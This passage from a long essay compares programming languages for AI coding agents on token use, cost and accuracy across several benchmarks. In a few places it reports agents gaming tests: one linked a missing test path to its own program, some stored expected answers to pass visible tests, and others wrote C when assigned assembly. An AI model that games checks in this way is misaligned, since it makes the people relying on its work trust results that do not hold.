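One project can't establish such a general conclusion, and I think the conclusion confuses the model's unfamiliarity with Tacit with the wordiness of the language itself. A model trained on Tacit would make fewer mistakes and might write neater code. But with the same tokenizer, an expression like `@add (@mul nn 50000) (@add i 2)` would take the same number of tokens however well the model knew the language. Much of the length of Tacit code comes from the language's design, including the decision to do without shorthand.

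Training matters more for whether a model gets the code right. One example is Zero, an experimental language for agents that the engineer Chris Tate built, according to *Vercel Labs Builds a Programming Language Designed for AI Agents*. truffle-dev's *agentlang-index* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 20 tasks in five languages. The models scored 70% to 95% in TypeScript, Rust, Go and Python, and 0% in Zero.

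But the prompts in truffle-dev's *agentlang-spec* (2026) include only a short block about each language, covering such things as the file name, how the program receives its input, and known pitfalls. A model that hasn't trained on Zero can't work out the rest of the language from that. The scores of zero are a reasonable measure of how models do without being taught the language, but they provide little evidence about Zero's design.

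Willison (2025) thinks that most languages resemble existing ones, so a few thousand tokens of explanation and examples should often be enough to teach a model a new one, especially if an agent can also run the compiler. He had a chance to try this with NanoLang, a small language that Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, designed to be easy for both people and models to read. NanoLang makes tests mandatory and translates programs into C.

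Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 NanoLang's guide for models and asked for a program that draws the Mandelbrot set. The program didn't compile. He then had Claude Code look at the compiler's output inside a copy of the project, where it searched the example programs and produced a working version. This is only one program, and NanoLang is promoted for clear syntax and testing, with no figure for tokens saved. But the result fits Tacit's, where a strong model also did much better once it could see its errors.

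The best evidence against the training explanation comes from Vera, another language for models. Vera replaces variable names with typed references and makes programmers state each function's effects and *contracts*, the conditions that its inputs and results must meet. Its maker's benchmark, VeraBench, gives each model a description of the language in the prompt. These are the shares of 50 problems on which the resulting programs ran correctly:

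| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% |

Vera's maker argues in the documentation for VeraBench that language design matters more than the amount of training data. The benchmark results only partly support that. Two models, both from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better in Vera than in TypeScript, and only one of them also beat its Python score. The averages are about 87% for Vera, 89% for TypeScript and 93% for Python. That gap is still small for a language the models had to learn from the prompt, which suggests that a lack of training data isn't an absolute barrier. The results would be more convincing if someone other than Vera's maker had chosen the problems.

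Models may struggle more with obscure languages on larger jobs. Luu had agents write a complete decompressor and a document converter, and found that relatively obscure languages tended to do poorly. He suggests that an obscure, dense language might make sense for somebody with the budget to train a model on it, but that most people should stick with a mainstream one.

### GlyphLang, NERD and ilo

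Other designers have tried to make code much shorter than Tacit's. GlyphLang uses symbols for common parts of a web program: `@` marks an address the program responds to, `$` a variable and `>` a returned value. In *GlyphLang*, goose0004 reports the 45% saving in tokens over Python and a saving of about 63% over Java, but doesn't list the programs that either figure is based on.

The example in the announcement saves much less. It looks up a user in a database, which takes roughly 35 tokens in Python and 30 in GlyphLang with GPT-4's tokenizer. The database request is the longest line and is almost identical in both. As one commenter pointed out, the symbols replace words such as `return` that were already single tokens. The savings come instead from leaving out the function's name and the call that converts the answer to JSON. A Python web library could do the same.

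goose0004 wants models to write GlyphLang and people to review it, so whether models get it right is an obvious question. One commenter asked for tests of exactly that, and the discussion contains no answer. Another worried that a symbol like `@` already has too many meanings, since it appears in email addresses and in Python. goose0004 replied that the context makes the meaning clear and asked for examples of failures. Neither side had measured it.

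NERD uses words in place of operators, so `a + b` becomes something like `a plus b`. The words might be less ambiguous than the symbols, but with most tokenizers they don't save tokens, because both versions take three.

The designer of ilo has looked more closely at where the tokens go. The ilo manifesto sets out to minimise the total for getting from a request to working code:

total = language description + writing the program + reading existing code + error messages + retries

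This is the process count, and trying to reduce it gives the designer a reason to keep some longer names. In ilo's internal tests, agents confused very short function names with other identifiers, so the language uses `hmac-sha256` instead of something like `hs256`. It also keeps `true` and `nil`, because the symbols that might have replaced them led to more mistakes and wouldn't have saved a token.

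Elsewhere ilo is very terse. Operators come before the values they apply to, which makes brackets unnecessary. `(a * b) + c` becomes `+*a b c`, saving one token, and `((a + b) * c) >= 100` becomes `>=*+a b c 100`, saving three. The average saving over 25 such expressions was 22%. For entire programs, the designer says that Python takes three times as many tokens as ilo on a set of five tasks, and that Zero takes about as many as Python.

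Symbols also did better than keywords in ilo. This seems to contradict Tacit's comparison, but the two designers tested different notations. Tacit's symbolic candidate put spaces between the symbols and used numbers for variables, while ilo runs its symbols together and keeps short names. Whether symbols do better than words probably depends on the notation, so a designer has to count tokens for each one.

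The manifesto reports 10 out of 10 for accuracy over four types of task. That's encouraging, but perfect scores on so few types can't show how ilo would compare with Python on harder work. A script in the ilo project writes, compiles and repairs a program with Claude's Haiku and Sonnet models, and adds up the cost. Its results on a large set of tasks would be much more useful than the count for a single finished function.

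The designer does nothing to make the language itself easier for people to read. A formatter can print an expanded version when a person needs to review the code.

### What is a model's wish list worth?

Tacit began with Claude's description of its ideal language. Other people have asked for the same thing and got very different answers.

Avital Tamir, the software engineer behind Sever, gave Claude a free hand to invent a language purely for models. The result uses single letters for instructions and types. This program adds 10 and 20:

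`Pmain|Dmain[]I;La:I=10;Lb:I=20;R(a+b)`

One example in Sever's documentation looks compact but takes at least 20 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, while three lines of Python that print the same answer take about 15. Another example writes the sum as `+ab`, which could also refer to a single variable called `ab`. Claude's announcement promised 60% to 80% fewer tokens and called the language production-ready. Tamir presents Sever as a thought experiment or art piece, and when asked whether Claude's claims have any bearing on reality, answers "I doubt it!" Nobody seems to have tested whether models can write Sever correctly. It comes with a second format, based on JSON, for human readers.

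*The Language an LLM Would Invent* (Reitz, 2025) presents a proposal from Claude that is almost the opposite. Programs would be descriptions in plain English, and libraries would become available whenever the code seemed to need them. A value could be a range of probabilities, and a task could have a degree of urgency. According to the essay, people probably couldn't fully understand or use such a language. Nobody built it, so there are no measurements of token savings or correctness.

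One of the essay's examples shows the problem with programming in English. It replaces a Python function with a sentence asking for the *n*th element of a sequence that starts with 0 and 1, where each later number is the sum of the two before it. The sentence doesn't specify whether to count from zero or one, so when *n* is 1, the answer could be 1 or 0. The Python function counts from zero and returns 1.

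In AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026), the designs from Claude and OpenAI's GPT Codex both favor explicitness. Claude's design avoids free-form English because it is too ambiguous, and hidden behavior because it hinders models. Every function would list its effects, possible errors, tests, callers and the requirement it serves. This supporting information would take up about three times as much space as the program logic. That might make software easier to maintain, but it would take far more tokens. People would write a structured specification and read an automatically generated version that looks like Python.

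Claude's sample program also shows that supporting information can be wrong. Specification 0042 covers both looking up a user and creating one, yet the function that creates a user cites specification 0041. This is probably a slip in a mock-up, but in a real system a wrong reference could mislead the next model or person to work on the code, so a tool would have to check it. Claude then wrote a compiler for a similar language, PACT, and AkitaOnRails published the compiler online without having tested it.

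These answers can't all describe what a model needs. They seem more likely to reflect what was requested. In an essay, Reitz asks how "an artificial consciousness" might reinvent programming, and the answer reads like science fiction. The AkitaOnRails blogger already expected strict, strongly typed languages to suit a machine best, and both models gave roughly that answer. The blogger calls the exercise guesswork.

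A model can also repeat what people have written. Programmers publish ideas about languages for agents, and Ronacher's *A Language For Agents* (2026), for example, appeared on the same day as the AkitaOnRails post. Tacit's multiple views also had precedents. When a model's proposal matches expert opinion, the proposal may have come from that opinion. It could still be good, but the match isn't independent evidence for it.

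Some of the reasons that models give rest on mistakes about how models work. A language model only has access to what's in its context window, and it writes one token at a time, but in Reitz's essay Claude writes that a language model experiences all of a program's code simultaneously. In the AkitaOnRails version, it writes that a model could use UUIDs, which are long strings of random-looking letters and digits, as names. A UUID takes around 20 tokens, while an ordinary name often takes one or two. Meaningless names would probably also cause mistakes, since GPT-4.1 fixed fewer bugs when Hrubec and Cito shortened the variable names.

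So a wish list is best treated as a set of ideas to test. Asking the same model many times, with prompts that favor different answers, would show which wishes it repeats regardless of wording. To find out whether a feature it wishes for helps, a researcher would have to build two versions of a language that differ only in that feature and have the same models write programs in both. Tacit's evaluation didn't do this for effects or for its different views, so it doesn't show whether either helps.

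### Letting an agent change the language

Tacit's design was mostly fixed before other models tried to use it. A more ambitious proposal would let a coding agent edit its programming language while it works. The agent could run a set of test tasks, record each time it lacked a tool or some information, change the language, and run the tasks again.

Python's import lines show how this might help. These lines list the libraries a program uses and normally come at the top of the file. A model writes from top to bottom, so it has to predict which libraries it will need before it has written the code, and it sometimes lists some it never uses. An agent that kept making this mistake could move the list to the end. It could also give each part of a program a permanent label, then use the label to edit that part instead of finding and replacing text.

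The proposal would make the agent part of the language, so a change to one could also change the other. As a safeguard, the language could require the agent to prove that every edit preserves a stated safety property. This would protect only against dangers that someone had thought to include in the property.

So far there's only a small prototype, which handles a fragment of HTML and can't yet edit its own language. Even if the full system worked, it would make the teaching problem worse, because every change would take the language further from the model's training data and could make part of the primer out of date. The agent might also tailor the language to its test tasks and make other work harder. Anyone checking an old program would need to know which rules the language had when the agent wrote it.

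## Does a more concise language make coding agents cheaper or more accurate?

New languages are hard to test fairly because no model has trained on them. Established languages are easier to compare, and their programs differ enough in length to test whether conciseness makes agents cheaper. In the tests so far, the languages with the shortest programs often aren't the cheapest to use. Cost depends more on how many attempts an agent needs than on program length, and agents tend to need the fewest attempts in popular languages.

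### Adding up the tokens

The tokens an agent uses on a task come to roughly:

total = primer + reasoning + attempts × program length + tool output

Tool output is what the agent's commands return, such as compiler errors and test results. A concise language directly reduces only program length, and it can increase any of the other terms.

Suppose a program takes 800 tokens in an ordinary language and 400 in a concise one, but the model is less reliable in the concise language and makes one more failed attempt. That attempt adds 600 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of error messages.

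| | Ordinary language | Concise language |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Attempts × program length | 1 × 800 = 800 | 2 × 400 = 800 |
| Tool output | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,800 |

Halving the length saves nothing on code here, because the agent writes the program twice, and the total rises by 40%.

A harder task can give the opposite result. If the agent needed four attempts in the ordinary language (3,200 tokens of code) and five in the concise one (2,000 tokens), the concise language would save 1,200 tokens of code, more than the 800 that the extra failure adds. In practice, agents often change a few lines after an error instead of rewriting the whole program, so each failure uses fewer tokens, but shorter code also saves less.

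A new language also needs a primer. If the primer is 10,000 tokens long and the language saves 400 tokens per task, it takes 25 tasks to recover the tokens. The agent sends the primer with every request, so the number of tasks needed to recover its cost in money depends on how many requests each task takes. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, reading the primer once costs 8 cents, and writing 400 fewer tokens saves 1.6 cents per task. If there were no further charge for the primer, five tasks would recover the 8 cents. But sending it again adds 0.2 cents per request, even at the discounted price for stored text. With six requests per task, the saving falls to 0.4 cents, and it takes 20 tasks to recover the 8 cents. With eight requests, there is no saving left to recover it. Tacit's primer was more than 20,000 tokens long.

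### The same problems in four languages

Wu and colleagues made the most careful comparison of token use. They had five models attempt each of 100 programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 runs in total. OCaml, like Haskell, is a statically typed language with a reputation for conciseness. Gemma, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2 have downloadable weights, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are proprietary.

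The agent could see all the tests for a problem and run them with one command, and it had up to 40 turns and 10 minutes. The compilers were already set up, so it didn't need to use tokens on configuration. Wu and colleagues counted every token the model wrote, including its reasoning, but not the tokens it read, because those are much cheaper when the earlier conversation is stored.

Accuracy hardly depended on the language, except for Gemma, which solved 84% of the problems in Python but only 62% in OCaml. GPT-5.5 solved 100% in Python and 97% in OCaml.

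Token use is harder to compare, because a difficult problem can take many times as many tokens as an easy one in any language. Wu and colleagues therefore used a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical method that estimates a separate baseline for each problem:

log(tokens) = baseline for the problem + effect of the language + unexplained variation

The languages are then compared on the same problem. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so an effect of 0.525 means that a language takes e^0.525, or 1.69, times as many tokens as Python. These are the estimated ratios:

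| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Qwen | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Sonnet | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

OCaml took significantly more tokens than Python with every model. The estimates are fairly rough; for example, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen in OCaml runs from 1.44 to 1.98.

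The ratios describe a typical problem, but a few very hard problems can account for much of the total token use, so a language that uses fewer tokens on most problems can still use more over a whole set. Another measure is the total number of tokens, including those from failed runs, divided by the number of problems solved. By that measure, Gemma used 45,390 tokens per solved problem in OCaml and 31,768 in Python. With Sonnet, however, Python used the most tokens of the four languages, at 6,099, compared with 5,648 for OCaml and 4,534 for Rust.

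Lack of training data probably explains some of OCaml's higher cost, but it doesn't explain Java's. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. If companies train their models on a similar mix, the models should be about as good at Java as at Python. Four of the five models still used 18% to 34% more tokens in Java than in Python.

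### Where the tokens went

For the three models with downloadable weights, Wu and colleagues also measured the length of the final program, using GPT-4's tokenizer. The table shows medians, so the shares don't exactly match the other two columns.

| Language | Tokens written in the whole run | Tokens in the final program | Program's share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6,706 | 272 | 4.5% |
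| Rust | 4,300 | 303 | 7.3% |
| Java | 2,972 | 276 | 8.4% |
| Python | 2,548 | 190 | 5.8% |

OCaml was slightly more concise than Java and Rust here, but its programs were 82 tokens longer than Python's. Its runs used 4,158 more tokens than Python's, so the length of the final program accounts for only about 2% of the difference.

Errors accounted for much of the rest. In OCaml, 92% of Gemma's failed versions didn't compile, and the other 8% compiled but gave a wrong answer. On one problem, Gemma got stuck 14 times with the same algorithm, returning to the same type errors and sometimes reproducing an earlier version byte for byte. The algorithm was correct, and the program passed every test once Gemma identified the mistake.

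These loops also make a model read more. Gemma read a median of 84,781 tokens per run in OCaml and 9,558 in Python. It reached the 40-turn limit on 22 of the 100 OCaml problems, and never in the other languages.

Gemma also wasted tokens by rewriting solutions that already passed every test. It did this 258 times in Python, and more than half of these rewrites only tidied the code or tried to make it faster. It solved one problem on its second turn, then kept revising the solution until it ran out of time and never submitted it. One of its last changes adjusted the recursion depth, which limits how many times a function can call itself, in a program that didn't use recursion. These rewrites were most common in Python, so unfamiliar syntax can't be the cause. A more concise language would make them shorter but wouldn't prevent them.

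Some of the models' planning also ended up in the code. Qwen wrote one 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments. Other planning was in a different language from the one requested. GPT-5.5 used Python to test ideas on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. On one OCaml problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring in Python, where the length of OCaml code made no difference, and then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first try.

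The program probably makes up a larger share of a run's tokens when the model wastes fewer of them. GPT-5.5's median Python run was 643 tokens, of which it wrote 42 after reaching a correct solution. If its programs were about as long as the other models', the program would make up nearly a third of the run. Conciseness could therefore matter more as models improve, at least on small problems that they usually solve on the first try.

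### Cost follows the number of turns

Contest problems are short, and the agent starts with a blank file. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh tried a somewhat more realistic task. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a simplified version of Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code. It then had to add features to that program. Endoh repeated both steps 20 times in each of 13 languages, and also in Python and Ruby with a type checker, for 600 runs in all.

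In this selection of the results, a turn is one exchange between the agent and the model:

| Language | Lines in the finished program | Turns | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 219 | 13.0 | $0.36 |
| Python | 235 | 13.1 | $0.38 |
| JavaScript | 248 | 13.2 | $0.39 |
| Java | 303 | 18.3 | $0.50 |
| Python with type checking | 326 | 21.4 | $0.57 |
| OCaml | 216 | 20.4 | $0.58 |
| C | 517 | 21.9 | $0.74 |
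| Haskell | 224 | 26.7 | $0.74 |
| Ruby with type checking | 304 | 37.4 | $0.84 |

OCaml programs had the fewest lines but cost 61% more than Ruby programs. Haskell programs were less than half as long as C programs but cost the same. Endoh thinks OCaml and Haskell were expensive because the model reasoned more when using them.

Over all 15 configurations, Endoh's averages give a correlation of about 0.91 between cost and the number of turns, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only about 0.42 between cost and lines of code. Lines aren't the same as tokens, since a line of Haskell can contain a lot, but the gap between the two correlations is large. An agent that takes more turns writes more and rereads the whole conversation each turn.

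Setting up a project may account for some of the additional turns. Many languages need configuration files, while a small Python, Ruby or JavaScript program can be a single file. Producing the first version took more than twice as long in OCaml as in JavaScript (81 seconds compared with 36), but adding the new features took only slightly longer (47 seconds compared with 45). The penalty for using OCaml might therefore be much smaller in an existing project than in a new one.

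Endoh helps develop Ruby, which came first, and tells readers to keep that bias in mind. The tests also have more serious problems. Luu found that one of them looked for the program in a folder where it didn't exist. During the first Go run, the agent got round this by linking that location to its own program. The link stayed in place, so from then on that test ran the Go program, whichever language Endoh was testing.

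Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh suggested that difficult languages might be to blame, but the Rust runs failed because Endoh's system scored them before the link existed. When Luu tested the Rust programs properly, they all passed. Two other tests were faulty and let programs pass regardless of the value the tests were supposed to check. Many programs passed every test despite leaving out large parts of the specification.

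So the benchmark is weak evidence about which languages lead to correct programs. Its cost figures are more useful because they record what the agents spent, although some agents may have spent part of that trying to fix a test that couldn't pass. The figures also measure the cost of passing weak tests, and a complete program may cost more.

### Larger programs

Luu objects that the tasks in Wu and colleagues' experiment, like those in Alderson's comparison, are too small. GPT-5.5 often needed only about a thousand tokens per problem. The agents could also see every test and were told that no other tests mattered. In Luu's experience, this leads to code that passes the tests but fails in real use.

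Luu therefore gave GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best publicly available GPT model, two much larger jobs. The first was to write a decoder for Zstandard, a widely used compression format, from its official specification. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the tests. The second was to recreate Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The agents could see some of the tests for this job, but Luu scored the results on others they hadn't seen.

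In an earlier version of the Pandoc task, several agents passed every visible test with code that Luu calls uselessly brittle. Some had stored the expected answers. When Luu told agents that there were hidden tests, they scored lower on the visible tests and higher on the hidden ones.

Luu ran both tasks at medium effort and at "ultra", a setting at which the agent works for much longer. Before looking at the results, he wrote down some predictions:

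| Prediction | Confidence | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically typed languages won't be better overall | 95% | Seems correct |
| Statically typed languages will do somewhat better at ultra effort | 60% | Probably wrong, but unclear |
| Very dense languages like J won't be the best | 98% | Seems correct |

Whether dynamically typed languages had an advantage depended on the task and the effort level. On the decoder task at medium effort, they generally scored better for less money, leaving aside obscure languages, which seemed to support the case for concise languages. At ultra effort that pattern disappeared, and a couple of statically typed languages did best. On Pandoc, neither group had a clear advantage.

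J had the shortest programs in Alderson's *which programming languages are most token efficient*, but it did badly on the decoder. Assembly language, in which a programmer writes out individual processor instructions, also did badly, especially on Pandoc. The two languages are near opposite extremes of program length, but both are awkward for people to write large programs in, and both probably have less training data than mainstream languages.

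Results can depend on a single detail of a language, as they did for Clojure, the most concise of Alderson's original 19 languages. Clojure's usual way of converting a number to a byte produces an error for values from 128 to 255, which compressed data also contains. This caused test failures in 36 of the 40 decoders that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at medium effort, and in 5 of 40 at ultra. Clojure did much better on Pandoc, where this problem hardly matters. An agent that could see the tests would have fixed the mistake, but doing so would have taken time and tokens.

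Coding agents tended to be cheaper and more accurate in popular languages on these tasks, but the link was only weak to moderate. PHP did fine despite its reputation for bad example code, and Haskell didn't benefit from being unusually expressive.

Luu warns against ranking individual languages from two tasks, since most low scores came from quirks like Clojure's. He also had coding agents set up the experiments, and had to correct more than a hundred faults. In one, the agents assigned to assembly language wrote C and had a compiler translate it. He expects that other faults remain. A third task, a board game with confusing rules, couldn't be used to compare languages because agents scored close to zero in all of them.

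The results are still good evidence against the claim that concise languages generally make agents cheaper, because a general effect should have appeared at both effort levels and on both tasks.

A test score can also leave out the cost of fixing errors that the tests miss. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored table, in every C version and all but one of the C++ versions. Luu estimates that fixing them would make those versions much more expensive than the Rust ones.

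The tasks are even longer in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and look at some example tests. The paper compares Python, C, Rust, Go, OCaml and Ada on 19 programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models recreated about the same share of programs in each language. Successful solutions in Ada, which engineers mostly use for aircraft and defence systems, took about 25% more tokens than average. Ada has roughly 200 times less training data than Python or C.

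That penalty is smaller than most of the OCaml penalties on the contest problems. One possible reason is that a model makes many of its syntax errors early, so they matter less in a long project. But the 25% figure covers only successful runs and could partly reflect Ada's wordiness.

The cost of writing out a program is also small compared with the cost of developing it. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and the new version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. If it was as long as the original and each line took 10 tokens, writing it out once would use 160,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, that would cost $6.40, less than 3% of the $251 total.

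### Accuracy when the model gets one attempt

An agent can usually correct its mistakes, so a difficult language mostly makes it more expensive. When a model gets only one attempt, the same difficulties lower its score. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, gave 24 models LiveCodeBench problems in 12 languages, with one attempt per problem and no feedback from a compiler. These are the percentages that three of the best models solved, averaged over ten runs:

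| Model | Python | Ruby | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 74.0 | 49.4 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 63.1 |

Ruby programs are usually much shorter than Java or C++ programs, but no model in the table did better in Ruby. Qwen scored about 25 points lower in Ruby than in Java or C++. Ruby's slower speed can't be the main reason for the gap, even with the benchmark's limit of six seconds per test, because GPT-OSS did almost equally well in all five languages.

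Ivanova and colleagues report weaker results in statically typed and less common languages. The table fits the claim about less common languages better than the one about static typing, since C++ and Java are both statically typed. The difference between Qwen and GPT-OSS also suggests that results depend heavily on how a company trains its model. Most of these models date from 2025, so the exact scores may not apply to current ones.

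A researcher could separate the effects of familiarity and conciseness by comparing a common language with a rare one whose programs are about as long. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs coding abilities across programming languages* comes close by comparing two versions of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. LeetCode has 15 times as many published solutions for MySQL as for Oracle SQL. All five models scored lower in Oracle SQL than in MySQL, by 10 to 19 percentage points. The two versions look very similar, so length is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Either the models know Oracle's rules less well, or they had already seen more of the MySQL answers in training.

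With feedback, most of these differences disappear for strong models. In *AoC 2025 LLM benchmark recap*, Thomas had models solve puzzles from Advent of Code, an annual programming event, in 12 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed no retries in any of them. OCaml and ReScript came last overall because other models struggled with the tools and usual coding style of those languages. Choosing a different language may therefore do little to improve the strongest models' accuracy on small tasks.

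### When shorter output costs more

People also try to save tokens outside the programming language. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes attempts to reduce the other parts of the token total for Copilot, the company's coding assistant.

GitHub tested RTK, a tool that shortens the output of an agent's commands before the model reads it. The model sometimes needed text that RTK had removed, so it opened the full output or ran the command again. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer. GitHub had the same problem when it tried to compress the output of `git diff`, a command that lists changes to code.

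GitHub reduced Copilot's model costs with a simpler change, removing the line numbers that Copilot added to each file the model opened. Copilot's editing tools no longer needed them. Costs fell by about 5% in GitHub's benchmarks and 3% for real users, with no measurable loss of quality.

GitHub cut Copilot's instructions for starting several agents at once by about half. The shorter version accidentally turned cautious advice about working in parallel into a strict rule, so agents that could have worked at the same time ran one after another. GitHub's tests missed this, and the company discovered the problem only when it tried the new instructions with users. Shortening a primer could remove an important rule in the same way, so it makes sense to test the primer again after each cut.

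### Newer models and longer sessions

All the models in these language comparisons came out before September 2026. Epoch AI now runs each program on its MirrorCode leaderboard in two languages, usually Go and Ada, but combines the results into one score per model. Other recent benchmarks give some idea of how much the language could matter compared with the choice of model.

The Kotlin Benchmark tests agents on realistic tasks in one language, Kotlin. In the November 2026 version, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 completed 68.0% of tasks at an average cost of $0.22. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra completed 70.7% at $3.13, about 14 times as much. None of the language differences described above comes close to that cost gap. Token count isn't a reliable guide to cost. Codex with the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra used 3.83 million tokens per task and cost $0.36, while Claude Code with Fable 5.1 used 1.84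 million and cost $2.64.

Token totals are much larger in Vals AI's *Code Migration*, where models rewrite working programs in another language. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader in October 2026, used about 352 million tokens per test, which cost $75.83 and took 3 hours and 20 minutes. At the 52.8 tokens per second quoted earlier for Claude Opus 5, a model could write only about 630,000 tokens in that time. Even if Sonnet is several times faster, nearly all of the 352 million must have been tokens it read, and most of those were probably the same text read repeatedly.

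The best argument for concise code in long sessions is the cost of rereading it. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading a stored token 200 times costs as much as writing it once. If a file stays in the conversation for hundreds of requests, rereading it could cost more in total than writing it did.

Luu's Pandoc task partly tests this, because most of the ultra runs lasted more than 12 hours and he compared their total cost. Very dense languages still had no clear advantage. But those agents were writing a new program. A concise language would have the best chance of saving money when an agent makes small changes to a large existing program, because the agent then reads much more code than it writes. Testing that would require equivalent large programs in several languages and the same set of changes to make to each.

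## Which languages do models choose, and how do they fare in ones they hardly know?

A concise language can save tokens only if models use it and write it well. When a prompt doesn't name a language, models mostly write Python. The strongest models can work in languages they have hardly seen, but often need many more tokens.

### What models pick when nobody names a language

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took tasks from six existing collections, removed any that mentioned a programming language, and asked each model for three solutions per task. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks. Java came second for all eight.

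Python is a reasonable choice for short exercises, so the researchers also described five larger projects that suit it badly, mostly because it runs slowly and doesn't handle parallel work well. Each model wrote the first code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in 8. No model ever used Rust. For a trading platform that had to react with very little delay, five models used Python all 100 times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly chose Java.

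When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

None of this tested whether models prefer compact code. Python is both familiar and fairly concise, so either quality could explain its popularity. But the runners-up are Java, which is wordy, and JavaScript, which used the most tokens of the dynamically typed languages in Alderson's comparison. Ruby programs are usually much shorter than Java ones, yet Ruby's highest listed share in any of the six collections is 0.5%. Familiarity therefore seems to explain the models' choices much better than brevity does. Their choice of libraries followed the same pattern. They used pandas, an established data library, in 58% of a set of Python tasks, and never used Polars, a newer library that does similar things.

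But familiarity doesn't depend only on how much code exists. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that JavaScript makes up 17% of The Stack v2 and Python less than 4%. Twist and colleagues suspect that companies favor Python when they select training data or in the later stages of training.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may choose differently. Vaughan (2026) describes a larger follow-up, LangChoiceBench, which covers 25 models and 28 projects in areas where Python is often a poor default. It also includes 9,826 records of the models' reasoning, which could show whether a model ever mentions program length when it picks a language. However, the reasons a model gives aren't always the ones that determined its choice.

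### Languages almost nobody uses

To see how models cope without much training data, Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five esoteric languages, which people mostly design as puzzles or jokes. They wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and gave five models the full documentation for each language. The strongest models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. The last column shows the best score that any model reached with any style of prompt:

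| Language | What a program looks like | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight symbols that change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | one-character commands on a grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | a play whose dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 2.5% |

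Python has 684,596 projects by the same count. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. The 11.2% came from GPT-5.4, which could see the results of running its program and had up to five attempts.

Sharma and Chopra think the main cause is missing training data. They point out that AI systems solve much harder problems in mathematics, so the difficulty of the tasks can't explain such low scores. But a language can also be hard to write however well somebody knows it. This piece of Brainfuck adds the second memory cell to the first:

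`>[-<+>]<`

The first `>` moves to the second cell. The bracketed code repeats until that cell reaches zero. Each pass subtracts 1 from it, moves left, adds 1 to the first cell and moves back. Even reading a number is laborious, because the program receives the digit 5 as the character code 53 and has to assemble longer numbers digit by digit. A person with years of practice would still make mistakes.

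The scores don't follow the amount of public code very closely either. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer projects than Whitespace, where they scored zero. That zero may partly reflect the format, since the interpreter rejected any program with a visible character in it. Models kept adding visible text, such as the marks that set off code in a chat, even when the prompt told them not to. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their explanation would take a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language that some models train on more than others.

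They also cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues that included Pyth, a language built on Python for writing the shortest possible programs. Examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth's resemblance to Python may have helped, but the model still failed more than two-thirds of the time, so using Pyth won't save many tokens.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

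The results change completely when models can use tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent could write files, run programs as often as it liked and reuse its work from earlier problems. It then had three chances to submit each solution to six hidden tests, and learned only how many of them the program passed. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 80:

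| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
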